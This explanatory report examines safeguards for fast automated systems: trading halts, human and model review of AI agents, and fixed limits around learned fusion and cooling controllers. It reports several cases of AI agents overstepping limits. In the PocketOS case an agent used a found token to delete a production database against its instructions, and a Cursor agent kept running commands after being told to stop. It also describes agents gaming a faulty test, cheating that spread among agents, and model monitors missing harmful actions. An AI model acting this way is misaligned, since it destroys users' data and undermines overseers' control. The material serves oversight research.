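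Market-wide trading halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. Under the rules described in the SEC's 2012 *Investor Bulletin*, a fall of 7% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onward, but a fall of 20% ends trading for the day at any time. The exchanges used the 7% halt on four days in March 2020.

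### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide halt rule on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the index reached the 7% limit at 1:33. On 7 January, the index reached the 5% limit at 9:42 a.m. and the 7% limit at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The market was open for roughly 13 minutes that day. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that prices in Shanghai were then 12% below their end-of-December level. The regulator suspended the halts that evening.

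The rule's design was part of the problem. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that analysts thought the limits were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points closed the market for the day, whereas the first two American limits are six points apart. Chinese investors who resumed trading with the market down 5% had good reason to fear they would soon be unable to sell.

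Economists call the resulting rush the magnet effect. An investor who needs to sell by the end of the day would normally spread out the sales to get a better price. If a halt seems close, the same investor may sell everything immediately. Many such sales push the price towards the limit and trigger the halt the investors were trying to avoid. Because traders know where the limit is, a price can move faster as it nears the limit, whereas nearing the trip point does not make the pressure in a vessel rise faster.

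Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for this effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index neared a limit, sudden price jumps became significantly more likely, but a further fall did not, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. Traders also wanted to trade more, but the supply of offers to trade did not grow. In a comparison period without halts, the index also moved far enough to have triggered one, but being near that level had no significant effect on jumps.

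The comparison makes the magnet effect more credible, but it rests on four trading days with halts, two of which ended in a crash. Jian and colleagues argue that there was no major economic news in that period. That is doubtful, because China's central bank guided the currency lower on 7 January and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire the next day. Earlier research on the magnet effect, which mostly concerns price limits on single shares, is divided.

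The spokesman for China's regulator told reporters that the halts were not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. Kim, Suardi and Zhao find in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new prices and added to volatility. They stress that individual investors dominate the Chinese market, so the results may not carry over to markets where large institutions do most of the trading.

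### Over a thousand halts in one day

The American price bands also ran into trouble on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* cites an SEC research note that counted 1,278 trading pauses that day. Of those, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like those of a company. Trading in each of these products paused about three times on average, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had no pauses.

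A fund's price should stay close to the value of the shares it owns, because traders can profit from any gap. To do so, they need to know what those shares are worth. Many of the shares had not yet started trading on the New York Stock Exchange that morning, so even when a pause in a fund's trading gave people time, they lacked the prices they needed to use it well.

Cornerstone Research, a consultancy working for the SEC, examined 462 funds in *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). It found that 90 had at least one trading pause, 50 had more than four, and one had 11. The funds with pauses also had the widest spreads, the gaps between the best prices for buying and selling. Of three large funds that follow the S&P 500, two tracked the index fairly closely, with spreads about six times wider than normal. The third had two pauses, and between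 those pauses its spread reached more than 250 times the average.

The pauses may have driven away the traders who normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of its holdings. But a fund whose trading has already broken down is also more likely to be paused, so the comparison cannot show whether the pauses caused the breakdown or followed it. Cornerstone described its work as exploratory and did not try to separate the two explanations.

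Meanwhile, the market-wide halt was not triggered. According to the SEC research note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund that follows the S&P 500 fell by as much as 7.8%, but the official index fell by only 5.2%, short of the 7% limit. The index used prices from each share's main exchange. Five minutes after the opening, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its companies in the index, and the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. Like the pilots of the 737 MAX, the exchanges were relying on a mechanism with a bad reading, which in this case failed to act when it arguably should have.

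Defenders of the price bands blame the way trading restarted. ICI, which represents investment funds, argues that the pauses worked but that exchanges had different rules for setting the first price afterwards. One exchange limited how far that price could be from the last trade. If the true price was outside the limit, trading could resume at the wrong price and soon pause again. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* proposed wider limits on reopening prices and automatic extensions of a halt when buyers' and sellers' prices remained far apart. Under these proposals, ending a halt is a separate design problem, like deciding when a learned controller may regain authority from its fallback.

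### Trading overnight and trading by AI

American price bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., as *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* points out, but exchanges are preparing to trade through most of the night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes their May 2026 request for temporary bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The lower band would be 20% below the official close or the last sale by 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band would be 20% above whichever is higher. For shares that closed at $1 or more, each band would be at least $3 from the price used to set it.

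Unlike the daytime bands, the overnight price bands would not move during the session, and reaching one would not start a five-minute pause. Few people and firms trade at night, so a short pause might not bring in anyone new. If trading went badly wrong, a share's main exchange could halt the share, which could not reopen until the overnight session had ended. The exchanges accept that fixed bands could keep prices from reflecting real news and plan to replace them with moving ones once they have data on overnight trading.

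Neither the proposed bands nor Rule 15c3-5 depends on how a program decides what to trade. The definition of algorithmic trading that the FCA uses covers any computer algorithm that sets an order's timing, price or quantity with little or no human involvement, which would include a learned model. The selling algorithm in the flash crash and Knight's Power Peg both followed rules that people had written, so these cases are evidence about fast trading but don't show the dangers of learned control.

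The difference hardly matters for a pre-trade limit, since a $4 billion block works the same way whatever produced the order. It could matter more for halts, because an exchange cannot inspect every participant's model to find out how it will trade as a price approaches a published limit. If many firms used similar models, they might all sell at the same point before a halt and still trade alike after it.

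## Software agents that act faster than people can review

A pre-trade limit works because a computer can check the price and size of every order. An agent, meaning a software system built on a learned model that acts through tools, accounts or other programs, also does things that are harder to measure. It may edit code, send an email or delete a file. Many companies therefore ask a person to approve each action before the agent carries it out. One person can do that for one slow agent, but a company with fifty fast agents soon will not have enough people to review every action.

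### How many reviewers fifty agents need

Suppose each of the fifty agents takes 120 actions an hour and a person needs one minute to review an action. Together the agents take 6,000 actions an hour. A reviewer working without breaks can check 60 an hour, so the company needs 100 reviewers, or two for every agent.

The company could instead ask people to review only the actions that a filter flags. If the filter flags 1% of actions, 60 an hour reach a person, which is the most one reviewer can handle. But flagged actions arrive unevenly. In some minutes three arrive and two have to wait. In others none arrives, and the reviewer can't save the spare time for later. The queue therefore tends to grow, even though the average number of flagged actions per hour is within the reviewer's capacity.

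Reviewer utilisation is the share of the reviewers' time that the work takes up:

utilisation = actions to review per hour × hours per review ÷ number of reviewers

In this example it is 60 × 1/60 ÷ 1 = 1, or 100%. Waits become long well before that point. If actions arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average, a standard result from queueing theory gives the wait for a single reviewer:

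average wait = average review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

| Actions to review per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 48 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 60 | 100% | Keeps growing |

At 60 actions an hour, a second reviewer would halve utilisation and cut the average wait to about 20 seconds. Each reviewer would then be idle half the time, which keeps the wait short, though it may look wasteful to a manager.

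The damage from a long queue depends on what the agents do while they wait. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue can never exceed fifty actions, but the agents get less work done. One reviewer who checked every action would limit the fifty agents to a combined 60 actions an hour, or 1% of their normal output. If the agents carry on without an answer, their actions take effect before anyone checks them, so the reviewer can only find damage after it has happened.

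Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Once its sessions last for hours or several run in parallel, reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*).

### Reviewing twice as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how reviewers at one company responded when their workload doubled. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

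By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. If a reviewer had started out busy 45% of the time and still spent as long on each request, they would now have been busy 90% of the time, and the average wait would have grown elevenfold.

People gave many pull requests less attention. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The total number of pull requests grew so much that the number no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written comment from a person also rose, by about two-thirds, roughly as much as the number of reviewers did. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful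 reading, and people either approved the extra requests without comment or did not review them.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss many defects and do not show whether the code will be hard to maintain. Code is also a favourable case for light review because developers can usually restore the previous version.

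### What users approve and when they interrupt

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Users could approve that many without being careless, because most requests were probably for harmless commands. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do refuse requests that are larger and less frequent.

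Anthropic then commissioned a test with 1,053 paid participants. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 participants, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The participants had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and developers guarding their own data might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace these requests with an automatic check. The decline during the session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low throughout. Part of the decline could still have another cause if the people who reached 50 requests were also those who clicked fastest.

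According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

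The data fit that reading but do not show that watching the agent prevents harm. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as in October 2025. At 120 actions an hour, an agent would take 90 actions in 45 minutes. A user who returned halfway through would first have to work out what the agent had done, much as a driver needs time to understand the road after taking over from automation.

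### The most that an agent can lose before it stops

If nobody approves actions in advance, the harm depends on how soon someone stops the agent. For an agent that spends money, a simple formula gives an upper limit:

maximum loss = action rate × loss limit per action × time to stop

The time to stop runs from the first harmful action until no more actions take effect. It includes the time to notice the problem, any wait for a free reviewer, the decision and the halt itself. At 2 actions a minute, $500 an action and 15 minutes to stop, the limit is

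2 × $500 × 15 = $15,000 per agent

or $750,000 for fifty agents. If 9 of the 15 minutes are a wait for a reviewer at 90% utilisation, removing that wait reduces the limit for all fifty to $300,000. An understaffed review desk can thus cost far more than the salary it saves.

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every action loses the full $500 and every agent fails at once. Simultaneous failure is plausible because fifty agents with the same model and instructions may all make the same mistake. The $500 limit must also be able to block a payment, unlike Knight Capital's $2 million limit, which could not stop an order.

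Even with a working limit, the formula fails for some actions. It treats loss as building up steadily, but an irreversible act such as deleting a database can do all its harm at once, so any delay in stopping it is too long. Other actions cause harm that a program cannot measure. An email that reveals customers' records costs nothing to send, so a spending limit would not block it.

The formula also underestimates the harm when agents set off other agents. Suppose each harmful action leads other agents to take an average of k more, and each of those leads to k more. If k is below 1, the total number of harmful actions is 1 ÷ (1 − k) times the original number. At k = 0.5 the harm doubles, so $750,000 becomes $1.5 million. If k is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something stops the whole group. Halting the first agent does not stop the work it has already passed on.

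### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers depended on. The company's founder, Crane, gives the timings in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

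The agent was working on a routine task in a separate test environment when it had a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, so its customers had no records of recent bookings when people arrived for their cars. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

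Railway later recovered the database. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, explains that the company's website already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could change their minds. Deletions requested by programs, including agents that act much faster than a person, took effect at once. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both. Under that rule, Crane's 10-minute response would have been early enough to cancel the deletion.

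The agent's instructions had told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Such instructions influence a model, but they do not block a command. The agent's authority came from the token, which PocketOS had created to manage web addresses without realising that it could also delete production data. Crane blames Railway, saying that users cannot restrict its tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick.

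### Permissions, approvals and spending limits

A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even if nobody had noticed the attempt. Hard-coded permissions take effect immediately and add nothing to a reviewer's queue, but someone must first work out which ones each task needs. If they allow too few, the agent keeps stopping, and its users are tempted to allow everything. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. The programmer Simon Willison still prefers restrictions to any kind of approval. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he writes that he is looking for a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

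If an agent needs dangerous powers to do its job, a company can require approval for selected actions only. Anthropic used a model to classify nearly a million actions by agents and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If fifty agents took irreversible actions at the same rate, 48 of their 6,000 actions an hour would need approval. One reviewer would be busy 80% of the time handling these, and the average wait would be 4 minutes. With two reviewers, the wait would be negligible.

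This works only if the software can identify an irreversible action before it happens. At PocketOS, the deletion request carried a valid token, and Railway's system processed it like any other request. Approving a plan at the start would not have been enough either, since the agent resorted to deletion only after it hit an unexpected error.

Rate and spending limits reduce the maximum loss. Halving the action rate halves the loss, but it also halves the useful work, so a limit on total spending is often better. If each agent may spend $2,000 a day, fifty agents can lose at most $100,000 that day, even if nobody notices until the evening. A limit of $500 per action would not cap the total, because an agent stuck in a loop could pay the same $400 invoice a hundred times. However, under the daily limit, an agent with a legitimate bill for $2,100 has to wait for a person to approve it.

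### Delay, undo and automatic halts

Delayed execution gives people more time to respond, whereas most safeguards try to shorten the response time. Railway's approach is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Delaying a deletion does little harm, apart from using storage and inconveniencing anyone who really wants the data gone. A delay is no use when the action is urgent, such as disconnecting a server that is leaking data. Somebody must also find out about the pending action before the delay ends, or the same harm happens two days later.

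A delay also lets an agent's changes accumulate so that a person can review them together. Railway's website, for example, shows users a list of proposed changes before any take effect. If 20 changes would take 20 minutes to check separately but 5 minutes as a list, the reviewer's utilisation falls by three-quarters. However, people may dismiss a long list without reading all of it. At Citigroup, for example, a trader dismissed 711 warnings with one click.

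Undoing an action on data requires a copy that the action cannot reach. According to Crane, PocketOS's backups were in the volume that the agent deleted. Railway says instead that the deletion made the backups appear unavailable, and that Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. Undoing a mistake also gets harder with time, because people build on the mistaken version. After PocketOS restored the old copy, some customers existed in its payment system but not in its database. Some actions, such as sending an email that someone has already read, cannot be undone.

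An automatic halt stops the agent when a count or measurement passes a fixed limit. In the spending example, a halt within one minute would reduce the maximum loss from $15,000 to $1,000 per agent. Claude Code's "auto mode", which uses a second model to check actions, has such a halt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent stops and asks a person for help after the second model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If no person is connected, the program ends.

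These numbers also determine how often the halt is a false alarm. Anthropic found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after an average of 5,000 actions, or about 42 hours at 120 actions an hour. Three wrong blocks in a row would almost never happen if they were independent, but they probably cluster, since an agent may respond to a block by trying something similar.

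Stopping an agent can also leave its work in a bad state. If it is halfway through moving customer records, some may be in the old database and some in the new one. Designers can avoid this by grouping steps so that either all of them take effect or none do, but they have to set this up before anyone needs to stop the agent.

The halt should also cut off the agent's tools, as a robot's emergency stop cuts the power, rather than rely on the model to obey a message. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a user told a Cursor agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

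### A second model as the reviewer

A model can review an action in seconds and without fatigue. Auto mode first applies fixed rules, which allow harmless actions such as reading a file. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because users can see and reverse those changes. A model reviews the remaining actions. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanation, which might be persuasive but wrong. The model makes a quick yes-or-no check, then reasons at more length about any action it flags.

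Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

| Review | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

At these rates, fifty agents taking 6,000 actions an hour would have about 510 actions wrongly blocked each hour with the quick check alone, and 24 with both stages. The second stage makes the system usable but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. The 17% is uncertain because it represents only nine actions.

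In the experiment with 1,053 participants, the model blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. People caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding a person to the model's review would have raised the total from 937 to 943. People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall but about 5% of those the model missed, which suggests that these were harder for people too. That person would also have been clicking through routine requests, and a specialist who saw only doubtful cases might catch more.

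Results from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and because users had chosen their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also describes a long session of its own in which Claude tried to end processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and to delete training jobs on hundreds of processors. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

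BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a less favourable result. In a test of 128 ambiguous permission cases, the model missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. The large gap between this and Anthropic's 89% success rate is plausible, because Anthropic's participants saw clearly dangerous commands. When Anthropic examined the cases its reviewer had missed, the model had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" code does not authorise an agent to overwrite the code's history.

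A model reviewer is fast but not hard-coded. Its behaviour comes from training, and nobody can list its responses in advance the way an engineer can for a spending limit. If the developer replaces the model, the old test results may no longer apply. A Simplex system avoids this problem because engineers have verified its monitor.

The reviewer may also share the agent's errors, particularly if both come from the same developer or learned from similar data. Missing information can also mislead both. According to the explanation the PocketOS agent generated afterwards, it had assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A reviewer that did not know what the volume contained could have made the same assumption, and both checks would have failed together. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

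### When a rejected action still spreads

Even an accurate reviewer may not stop a problem from spreading if other agents can see the work it rejects. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents had to solve programming problems that each had one faulty test. They could submit correct code that failed this test or report the fault. Some instead wrote code designed only to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

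In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents shared a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, where other agents could see a method that passed the test. Of the 172 agents who saw a rejected cheat, 59 still cheated. This suggests that a system should keep rejected work away from other agents, since a rejection label on its own gives limited protection.

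The cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid connected 256 agents so that each saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated every time. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A reviewer who took three rounds to respond would have faced almost three times as many cheating agents. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

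The results vary greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. Every task involved programming with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to agents that handle payments or email. But the experiments show that k in the loss calculation can be well above zero, and that testing an agent alone will not reveal it.

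### Approval, a power to stop and Article 14

Some companies that build and run agents now doubt that human approval is a good safeguard. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that people are "not terribly consistent" and that having a person in the loop is not necessarily the gold standard (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). His argument uses the normalisation of deviance, a concept from safety science that CXM (2026) describes as the gradual process by which shortcuts become accepted practice. Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end", according to the Executive Brief's *Amazon Security's Eric Brandwine says humans in the loop fail*.

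The evidence supports Brandwine's argument against frequent approvals. Participants in Anthropic's test became worse at catching dangerous commands as they received more requests, and reviewers in He's study approved more code without comment. The evidence against rare approvals of important actions is weaker, because users reject many of the plans they see.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, puts more weight on the ability to intervene. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he argues that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. He says companies should treat a model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or be compromised, and should keep the controls on what it can do outside the model. He accepts that models can check each other but warns that the result may be "nested black boxes",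 with one model that nobody can fully inspect watching another.

Brandwine and Nadella do not necessarily disagree, because a person can have the power to stop an agent without approving its every action. That power is most useful when harm builds up over minutes or hours, as when an agent keeps making bad payments. It would have done little for PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. Nadella's other demand, for limits on what a model can access, would have helped more in that case.

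The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the relevant part of the act, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

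The requirement is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). Even then, a coding agent like the one at PocketOS would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

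Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risk, its autonomy and the way people use it, but does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for purposes such as policing and border control.

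*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. Article 14 of the Act sets no maximum response time and no minimum number of reviewers, so a company could install a working stop button and still have nobody who would press it in time. The word "effectively" in the article gives regulators a basis for objecting to this. But to prove its oversight effective, a company would need figures that Article 14 does not ask for, including how fast the system acts, how long reviewers take to respond and how much harm the system can do before they respond.

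## Whether response time is the right basis for the division

The strong claim is that short deadlines call for hard-coded control. No single text sets out the whole argument for it, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision with a short deadline needs fast computation.
2. Fast computation is simple.
3. Engineers can verify simple controllers.
4. So a decision with a short deadline should go to a hard-coded controller.

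The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true. The premises apply to any controller, so a neural network that met the deadline would also be simple, and engineers could verify it. Excluding neural networks requires a further premise, that no learned controller is fast enough. That premise is false, because Figure's humanoid robots have a learned layer that issues 1,000 commands a second, and fusion researchers have used one that issues 10,000.

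The second premise is also wrong, because "simple" can mean either that a computation takes few steps or that a person can easily understand it. A trained network can be simple in the first sense without being simple in the second. Training does the slow work in advance, so the network runs very quickly, even though nobody wrote the rule it follows.

### A neural network with 50 microseconds to decide

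In a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine for fusion research, magnetic coils hold a hot, electrically charged gas called plasma away from the walls. A vertically stretched plasma keeps its heat better but is unstable. If it moves slightly up or down, it accelerates in that direction unless the coils push it back.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, gave a neural network control of all 19 coils of TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. The network had learned by trial and error in a simulator. In one experiment, the plasma was so stretched that any displacement grew at a rate of about 1,400 per second. The time available is then

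ln(final displacement ÷ initial displacement) ÷ growth rate

so a displacement of 1 millimetre would reach 10 centimetres in about 3.3 milliseconds. No person could take part in that decision. The network sent new commands every 100 microseconds and kept the plasma's outline within about 1.6 centimetres of its target on average.

Signal processing and logging took up half of each cycle, which left 50 microseconds for the network. The network has 266,280 parameters and does the same arithmetic whatever its inputs, so its running time is easier to limit than that of a program with many branches. Degrave and colleagues compiled it into code that is guaranteed to finish in time. Engineers could therefore be sure of the controller's response time but not that its responses were right, because Degrave and colleagues have no such guarantee for how the plasma will behave and leave the analysis of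 the controller's robustness to future work.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a network with nearly 200,000 parameters for a Chinese tokamak. In its basic form, it has one input, the plasma's height, and one output, a coil voltage, so an engineer could plot all its responses as a single curve. Degrave's network takes more than 90 measurements as input, and testing only ten values of each in every combination would take over 10⁹⁰ trials. Even a complete plot would show only the network's commands, and engineers would still need a model to predict how the plasma would respond.

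### The fixed protections around fusion controllers

In Degrave's experiments, a traditional controller formed the plasma and handed over to the network at a preset time. The network learned limits such as the maximum coil current during training, because the simulation ended with a large penalty whenever the network broke one. Such a network will usually stay within the limits, but the training doesn't guarantee it. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation and tested the new controllers on the same tokamak.

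Other teams put fixed limits on the commands themselves. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) describes a rule that clips any voltage command that changes by more than 20 volts per millisecond. On EXL-50U, the network can only output voltages from −180 to 180 volts. Such limits don't ensure that a command has the right effect. A steady 180 volts in the wrong direction would be within the limit but would still drive the plasma towards the wall.

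Xing and colleagues also gave the network control only for a preset period, after which the conventional controller resumed. In one discharge (a single run of the machine), this period began at 550 milliseconds and ended at 750. The network held the plasma steady for the first 100 milliseconds. The plasma current then began to fall, which made the training model less accurate, and the plasma started to swing up and down. The network kept control until the period ended because the rule depended only on time, whereas a Simplex monitor would have checked the state of the plasma.

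Across seven discharges, the network's average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the conventional controller's, and the network used lower coil voltages. The conventional controller's 100-millisecond period always came just before the network's, so the comparison would favour the network if the plasma tended to become calmer over time.

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that issued commands every 250 microseconds at the American tokamak DIII-D, while a separate hard-coded loop adjusted the plasma's vertical position every 50 microseconds. This arrangement fits the simple principle of assigning the faster layer to fixed control. But when the experimenters switched off the faster loop partway through one discharge, the network controlled the plasma just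 as well until the end. A fast fixed layer is therefore not always necessary, though a single discharge cannot show how often it would be needed.

Britain's MAST Upgrade tokamak also keeps its fastest controller hard-coded. In *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026) describe neural networks that predict how the plasma's shape will respond to each coil. These predictions update the existing controller about every 5 milliseconds, and the controller runs every 0.1 milliseconds. The machine's protection system stayed the same.

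That protection ended one discharge after 563 milliseconds, with a trip that guards measuring probes inside the vessel. Amorisco and colleagues suspect a bias in the real-time estimate of where the plasma met the wall, rather than the neural networks. The estimate showed the plasma following the requested path. If it was wrong, even a perfectly verified controller would have made the same mistake, and the trip worked because it did not rely on the estimate.

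The conventional controllers have not been proven safe either. Of 251 discharges on EXL-50U with the conventional controller in normal use, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical movement caused 77% of these. Research tokamaks can usually survive disruptions and start again, although Xing and colleagues warn that the forces can threaten the machine's structure.

Researchers have proposed a more cautious division where more is at stake. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (2024) studies how to shut down the plasma in SPARC, a planned tokamak whose fusion reactions should supply much of the plasma's heat. It suggests using a learned controller to design a library of control plans in advance, because people can check the library before the machine runs. The learned controller would stay out of live operation because it is hard to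 verify, not because it is too slow.

### Cooling a data centre every five minutes

If short deadlines were the reason for hard-coded control, a system with minutes between decisions should need little of it. Google's data centres are a test of this. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chooses the settings that should use the least.

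An earlier version, from 2016, only advised the operators, who then changed the settings themselves. They had plenty of time to make these decisions, but they found the work took too much effort, so they asked whether the system could do it for them and handed the decisions over.

Google put fixed limits on the new system. The system checks each proposed action against safety constraints set by the operators, and the data centre's local control system checks it against its own constraints before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and operators can return to the old rules at any time. Google also confined the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some energy savings for safety. Even so, the savings averaged about 30%.

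The time between cooling decisions at Google is three million times the time between commands at TCV. In both fields, engineers let a learned controller choose within fixed limits, so the division of authority can stay much the same even when response times differ this much.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar controller at a university and a commercial building. It had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later measurements, such as temperatures. The first kind is easy to guarantee, because the controller can discard any action that breaks a limit. The second kind depends on the future, so several neural networks predict the highest value that each measurement will reach. The controller keeps an action only if

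average prediction + α × disagreement between the networks ≤ limit

where α sets how cautious it is. Suppose that the networks predict a peak of 8°C on average, the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.5°C, and α is 2. The controller treats the peak as 9°C and rejects the action if the limit is 8.5°C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the limits on measurements hold only if the prediction model is right.

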